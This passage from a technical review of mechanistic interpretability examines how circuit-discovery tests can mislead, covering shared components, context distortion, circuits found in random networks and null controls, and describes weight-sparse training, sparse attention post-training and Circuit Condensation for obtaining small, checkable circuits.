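The model would fail without a part that every task needs, but that part may still belong to the causal field, like the radiation in Mackie's example. A component that merely keeps the residual stream in a usable state is background if the question is why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but it is part of the answer if the question is why the model produces a sensible word at all.

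But some shared components may do more than background processing. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which suggests a role unrelated to any particular task. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task, so they may perform a general retrieval step.

Earlier researchers found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani reply that the overlap could equally come from heads that every task needs.

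Activation patching could help separate these cases, because swapping activations between similar prompts with different answers preserves whatever the prompts have in common. If zeroing a block harms a task but swapping its activations does not, the block probably supplies background for that task. Li and Subramani used such pairs of prompts to find their circuits, but removed the circuits by replacing their activations with zeros or averages. With averages, the gap for EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks was still only 1.6 points.

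Recurrence across examples can also be a misleading sign of relevance. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found 256 sparse autoencoder features that appeared in at least half of the IOI examples' circuits. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing each example's own circuit made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary by example. The comparison is uneven, because each example's circuit was several times larger than the shared set. Still, keeping only the recurring features would have discarded those the model needed to choose the name.

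### Parts that work only when the rest is silent

Every sufficiency test changes the inputs that reach the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion and show that it can make researchers choose the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on a faithfulness score, based on the KL divergence from the full model, and on agreement, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model. For the year-range task, they instead counted any valid later year as correct. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the lower agreement.

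They first made the pairs without a search algorithm, by exchanging parts of known circuits for other parts of the model. On four tasks with published circuits, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of these pairs when the missing activations were replaced with activations from other prompts. When they were replaced with zeros, the score misranked 53.4% of the pairs for the year-range task, and the circuit it scored higher in those pairs did worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. For circuits found by four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, the score misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs with activations from other prompts.

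These figures do not directly measure whether the model uses a circuit, because agreement is also measured in runs where the rest of the model has altered activations. Some misrankings may arise only because matching probabilities is a different goal from matching answers. In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent misrankings and reversed 96 of them, which is better evidence that the altered inputs matter.

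A researcher can also check directly for components that become active only during the test, by comparing each component's activation in the isolated circuit with its activation in the intact model. In the preemption network, this comparison would show that the gate opens only in the isolated circuit. A difference identifies a component to investigate but does not prove that it is irrelevant, because a real cause will also behave somewhat differently when its inputs are altered.

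Because patches can work through dormant directions, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly concludes that claims of necessity and sufficiency hold only for the interventions and contexts tested. A feature may be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of how the feature works is wrong.

### Circuits that the search creates

A search can find a working circuit in a network that never learned the task. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, using image classifiers with random weights. Their algorithm scored every weight, kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and used gradient descent to adjust the scores but never the weights. In an untrained Wide ResNet-50, a large classifier, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34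 but matched its performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

They explain this by the number of subnetworks. If each has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S of them, the probability that none is good enough is roughly

$$(1 - q)^S$$

If q is one in a billion and there are ten billion subnetworks, the probability that none of them is good is about 0.00005. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent even though they share weights, but it shows why a large enough network is likely to contain a good one. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) extended the idea to transformers and argued that a single random layer could replace several if a different mask were used for each layer it replaced.

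The risk depends on which units a search can remove. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but about 85 million weights in its layers, so a search over weights can assemble a solution from vastly more combinations. DiscoGP, which masks weights as well as edges, is therefore at greater risk than a search over heads alone.

Training other parts along with the mask creates a further risk. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) trained a mask and a classifier together, so the classifier could learn some of the task itself. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, adapted this method to circuits and dropped the classifier. The adapted method, Subnetwork Probing, still came closer than ACDC to finding a circuit in the scrambled transformer.

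*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general version of this control. The name comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. For a neural network, the equivalent is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies and compute

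$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

where T is the score of the explanation for the real network and T_b is the score for copy b. If the real network beats all of 20 randomised copies, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise a single block, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each option tests something different; randomising one block, for example, tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used simple classifiers trained on activations, so they do not show how often circuit searches would fail the test.

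For circuits, researchers also have to decide what the subnetwork of a randomised copy should reproduce. If it only has to match the copy's own output, the test may be too easy, because an untrained model's output may hardly depend on the prompt. Requiring the right answers, or the trained model's answers, shows how much of the task the search can reproduce without training. The control can show that a result depends on training, but not that the model uses the circuit in normal operation, because the circuit may be a dormant backup acquired in training.

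### The assumptions behind causal claims

A circuit's score supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal route, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the metric measures the behaviour of interest.

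A review of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, and only three did even a partial sensitivity analysis. Eight relied wholly or partly on measures such as faithfulness to support causal claims, without separately stating the assumptions this required.

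Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the results do not show how common the problem is. They then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a dedicated section, but both worked mainly from titles and abstracts, which seldom show whether a paper has one. The coders agreed about how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

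Researchers can also test an assumption without listing it. Wang and colleagues checked whether their IOI circuit was complete and reported large gaps, which is more informative than stating that they assumed completeness.

Lin and Liu propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, explain what would justify it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For a sufficient circuit, authors would say, for example, whether a backup route might have produced the result.

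### Requiring several kinds of evidence

Each test misses something, so some researchers require circuits to pass several. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that calling a circuit necessary is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input without that circuit, so the claim depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

In the preemption network, any rule that requires both sufficiency and necessity would reject {C}, the only actual cause among the original components, unless the researcher held the gate at its normal value while ablating C.

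DiscoGP uses a form of necessity as a criterion in its search. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* describes how training pushes the model outside the circuit towards giving every answer the same probability. This is a better target than low accuracy, because a model that reliably gives the wrong answer still contains information about which answer is right.

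*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* combines the requirements of sufficiency and necessity with control of the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false selection. The method aims to exclude "ghost" components, which rank as important but fail under intervention. Without that control, testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at the 5% level could admit about 1,600 edges even if none mattered.

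A third requirement is invariance: a circuit should survive reasonable changes in the examples or the search. Anani and colleagues' certificates cover small changes to the dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests larger changes by finding a circuit on one kind of IOI sentence and evaluating it on another. In GPT-2, EAP found a circuit of 5% of the edges on sentences with the names in the order A, B, B. Its faithfulness score was −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the order B, A, B. A circuit found on the second order scored −0.25 and 0.12. A test of invariance is informative only if the circuit is already sufficient, and neither circuit works well even on its own kind of sentence, so the differences are weak evidence about whether the model uses separate mechanisms.

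*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) combines these requirements in a checklist for claims about minimal circuits. It covers sufficiency, necessity, sparsity, tests on new data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, and stability across both random starting points and different ways of breaking ties during pruning. In a demonstration, a toy explanation of indirect object identification (IOI) met most of the criteria but failed the two on stability. The checklist can expose missing evidence, but it cannot verify the evidence that researchers report.

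The table shows which irrelevant parts each test can exclude. "Sometimes" means that it can expose some cases but will miss others.

| Test | Idle parts | General-purpose parts | Parts active only under ablation | Circuits created by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits | no | no | no | no |
| Remove one edge at a time from the circuit | yes, but also rejects redundant parts | no | no | no |
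| Remove the circuit from the model and compare with a matched random set | no | no | sometimes | sometimes |
| Compare the harm to the task with the harm from removing other tasks' circuits | no | yes, but also rejects shared mechanisms | sometimes | sometimes |
| Compare activations in the circuit with those in the intact model | no | no | yes | sometimes |
| Repeat the search on untrained or scrambled networks | no | no | no | yes |
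| Repeat the search and the evaluation on new examples | no | no | no | sometimes |

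## Training models so that their circuits are small enough to check

The searches described so far leave the trained network unchanged. If its smallest circuit for a behaviour has hundreds of edges, nobody can test every subset of them. Some researchers have therefore started to train models with very few connections, or to retrain existing ones, so that a behaviour runs through a circuit small enough to examine completely.

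### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from 100% over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

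The nodes in their circuits are much smaller than attention heads and MLP blocks. Each node is a neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they used gradient descent to learn an on-off mask over the nodes, penalising both errors and the number of nodes kept. They fixed every removed node at its average value over the training data. The circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

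At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Part of this gap comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge, so a dense model would have more edges even with the same number of nodes. Gao and colleagues also ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance. Each circuit as a whole was therefore necessary as well as sufficient under mean ablation.

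One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so the final position attends to the opening mark and the head copies the mark's type to the output. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Only 41 edges connect the two neurons and the head's key and value coordinates to the rest of the model, and 9 of those are the circuit's own.

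A circuit for closing lists let the researchers predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, which a sufficiency test cannot do. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. In a very long list, this average should fall, so the model should close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

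To get such a simple circuit, however, Gao and colleagues removed one of two attention layers that were both active in the intact model and did much the same calculation, and scaled up the output of the other. They checked that the two signals were closely correlated and consider the merger harmless here, but warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition.

Gao and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over the training data instead of patching them between paired prompts. Patching misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, such as those that copy a variable's name, while averaging reveals them. However, averaging is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, and the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

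Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights have smaller circuits and predict better, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the inefficiency of training "terrible" but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

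Sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, so Gao and colleagues tried to link the two. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" before each attention and MLP block that convert either model's activations into the other's. The training penalised differences between the dense model's output and the output of mixed runs, in which one model finishes a computation that the other began.

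They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated the change that would make the sparse model's signal for the type of mark resemble the signal for a single mark, and converted it into a change to the dense model's activations. This patch made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that a researcher can use the sparse model to steer the dense one in two cases. The dense model may still do the tasks differently from the sparse one, because a patch can also work through a direction that is normally inactive.

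### Sparse models can still yield misleading circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons, but several of the circuits misrepresented the models.

In one task, about 10 nodes were enough for the model to continue a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Mia with "she". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The attention head that the pronoun circuit relies on attends strongly to the name in the intact model, but equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit can still perform the task because the remaining nodes respond to little except names.

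In another task, which resembled IOI, the model should continue "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged" with "him". The search used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one that didn't match the second's. The intact model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches, which differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, found a circuit that followed that rule.

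Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. The search replaced the values of removed nodes with zero rather than with their averages, which gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits but required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The rescaling steps may also contribute, because they amplify a weak signal once most of the other nodes are gone. Freezing the scales at their original values made the circuits much larger, and it improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

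Models trained to be sparse also contain redundant pathways. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports tests of 20-neuron circuits on 16 prompts in a small sparse model. On average, the circuits gave the right word almost exactly the same probability as the full model did. Ablating the circuits cut the word's probability at least fivefold for 11 prompts, but for some of the others much of the probability remained, which indicates that other pathways supported the same word.

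Individual weights in a sparse model can also be hard to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. They counted a rule as correct if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else did not. By their strictest standard, they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

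### Retraining the attention of an existing model

Another way to avoid the cost of sparse training is to start from a finished model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention link between two words a gate that is either open or closed. The gate for words i and j opens with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are the head's query and key and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Further training then solves

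$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \leq \tau$$

where θ is the model's weights, |A_l| is the number of open gates in layer l, CE is the model's prediction loss and τ is a limit close to the original loss.

Once its attention was made sparse, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the original models' circuits.

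These results do not prove that the circuits are minimal. Draye and colleagues ranked components by patching them one at a time, which can miss redundant components, and for each model they reported whichever ablation method gave the smallest circuits. They also made attention sparse for all text rather than for a particular behaviour.

### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar aims at one behaviour at a time. Circuit Condensation alternates between deleting edges and training the model to cope without them. The original weights stay fixed, and all the training goes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds 0.9% to 1.9% to the size of the models measured. The goal is

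$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{acc}(z, \theta) \geq \mathrm{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \quad \rho(\theta) \leq 1.05$$

Here z records which edges remain, ‖z‖₀ is their number, θ is the adapter and acc is accuracy on the task. The ratio ρ compares the adapted model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, with the original's. The method approaches the goal in rounds:

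1. **Rank** the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. **Prune** the lowest-ranked 30%. A deleted edge carries its activation from a corrupted prompt.
3. **Heal** the model by training the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's probabilities for the next token.
4. **Accept** the cut if the circuit and the full adapted model both stay accurate enough and perplexity stays within its limit. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

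The healing step trains the adapter on the original model's probabilities because training it on the right answers would let it relearn the task through whatever path remained.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, three times each. The condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. Running the same loop without the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times as large on average, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. The comparison leaves out methods such as Edge Pruning, which might have narrowed the gap.

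The table gives the average reduction for each behaviour and the adapted model's median accuracy before and after removing either the circuit or an equal number of random edges.

| Behaviour | EAP-IG's circuit relative to the condensed one | Accuracy, intact | Without the circuit | Without random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 times as large | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times | 74% | 22% | 62% |
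| Continuing a repeated sequence | 18.2 times | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Completing Python documentation | 2.7 times | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Chance is 50% for IOI, so removing the circuit destroys the behaviour in every row. The effect of condensation is also specific to the behaviour. After condensation for IOI, the smallest IOI circuit an ordinary search could find was typically 16 times smaller than in the original model, while circuits for the other three behaviours typically stayed the same size.

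Senthil Kumar also trained the edge masks and the adapter together, without the rounds. This joint training gave a smaller circuit than condensation in five of the 32 combinations, but no valid circuit in 20. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it kept 5 edges, while condensation kept 58. When the weights can change, the size of the smallest circuit therefore depends on how the researcher retrains the model as well as on the model itself.

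### Testing every subset and every pair

Nineteen of the 96 runs produced circuits with 13 edges or fewer, few enough to test every subset of each circuit's edges (5,952 subsets in all). In 11 of these circuits, no smaller subset was accurate enough. Seven others had one to three more edges than they needed, and the remaining circuit had 12 edges although 3 were enough. EAP-IG's circuits of matching accuracy had at least 68 edges, and 68 edges have about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

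This makes the 11 circuits subset-minimal for the chosen tolerance, test sentences and ablation method. They are not necessarily cardinally minimal, because a smaller circuit could use edges that the method had already deleted. The evidence is also narrow. Seventeen of the 19 circuits belong to two Gemma models, where the limit on perplexity rarely stopped the pruning, and none are for subject-verb agreement.

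Testing edges one at a time would have missed much of this. In circuits with at most 8 edges, removing any one edge usually lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. Across all circuits, the median share of edges whose removal alone had an effect this large was only between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the behaviour, even though removing a whole circuit destroyed the behaviour.

Senthil Kumar therefore tested every pair of edges in the circuits from 48 runs, comparing the damage from removing both edges with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. All 48 circuits, including those with only three edges, contained pairs for which the two differed, and an edge typically interacted with about seven others. In 87% of the strong interactions, removing both edges did less damage than the sum. This is expected when edges work in a chain, because removing one already stops the signal,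 but it can also happen because the first removal leaves little accuracy to lose. If edges backed each other up, removing both would do more damage than the sum.

In another test, Senthil Kumar checked whether the particular heads matter by replacing each head that feeds the output directly with another from the same layer. Accuracy fell by a median of 62 percentage points, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. Adding a random edge had no effect. This rules out that any head in the right layer would work, but it provides little evidence about the original model, because the adapter had learned to work with the chosen heads.

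### Whether the circuit still describes the original model

The main objection to this approach is that the circuit belongs to the altered model. Suppose retraining makes the output of the four-component network depend on C alone. A researcher could then prove that {C} is minimal and necessary in the retrained network, but retraining would have removed the original network's route through A and B.

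Senthil Kumar offers several kinds of evidence that condensation preserves the original computation. One is that the circuits give the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. But healing trains the circuits to match the original's outputs, so this agreement is weak evidence that the internal steps are the same.

Overlap with the original model's circuits is more direct evidence about those steps. In the median case, the EAP-IG circuit for the unmodified model contains every edge of the condensed one, compared with 8% expected by chance, and all the condensed edges fall within the top 13% of EAP-IG's ranking. Condensation therefore seldom builds a route from edges that had seemed unimportant. However, some of this overlap comes from the method itself, because the loop starts from the unmodified model and uses EAP-IG to choose what to cut. An edge can also remain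 in the graph but carry different information once the weights change.

The circuits also help to predict the original model's mistakes. The test compares an example the model gets wrong with one it gets right, and measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer less strongly on the first. Chance is 50%. Condensed circuits scored 89.4%, and EAP-IG circuits cut to the same number of edges scored 64.5%. Full-size EAP-IG circuits usually scored higher than the condensed ones, with a median of 98.1%. Only subject-verb agreement and repeated sequences had enough suitable errors to test.

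Wang and colleagues published a 26-head circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are in the published one. An EAP-IG circuit of equal accuracy has 61 heads, 36 of which have no published role. Condensation keeps far fewer unexplained heads, but it also drops nine published ones, including three of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar suggests that a ranking made on the intact model gives backups little weight, and describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it.

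Senthil Kumar then swapped the information that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, which should reverse the answer if the published account is right. The answer reversed in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the EAP-IG circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than the original model does, probably because other routes in the intact model can counteract the swap. Predictions based on the condensed circuit would therefore overestimate how often an edit to the original model works.

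The circuits' accuracy also depends on how the researcher fills in the missing edges. When averages replaced activations from corrupted prompts, two of the circuits for Python documentation, one with 64 edges and one with 512, fell to 0% accuracy. EAP-IG circuits that omit a similar share of the graph are similarly fragile. The adapted models are also slightly worse at predicting other text. Their perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by a median of 9%, although the method had kept the change within 5% on the text it used for checking.
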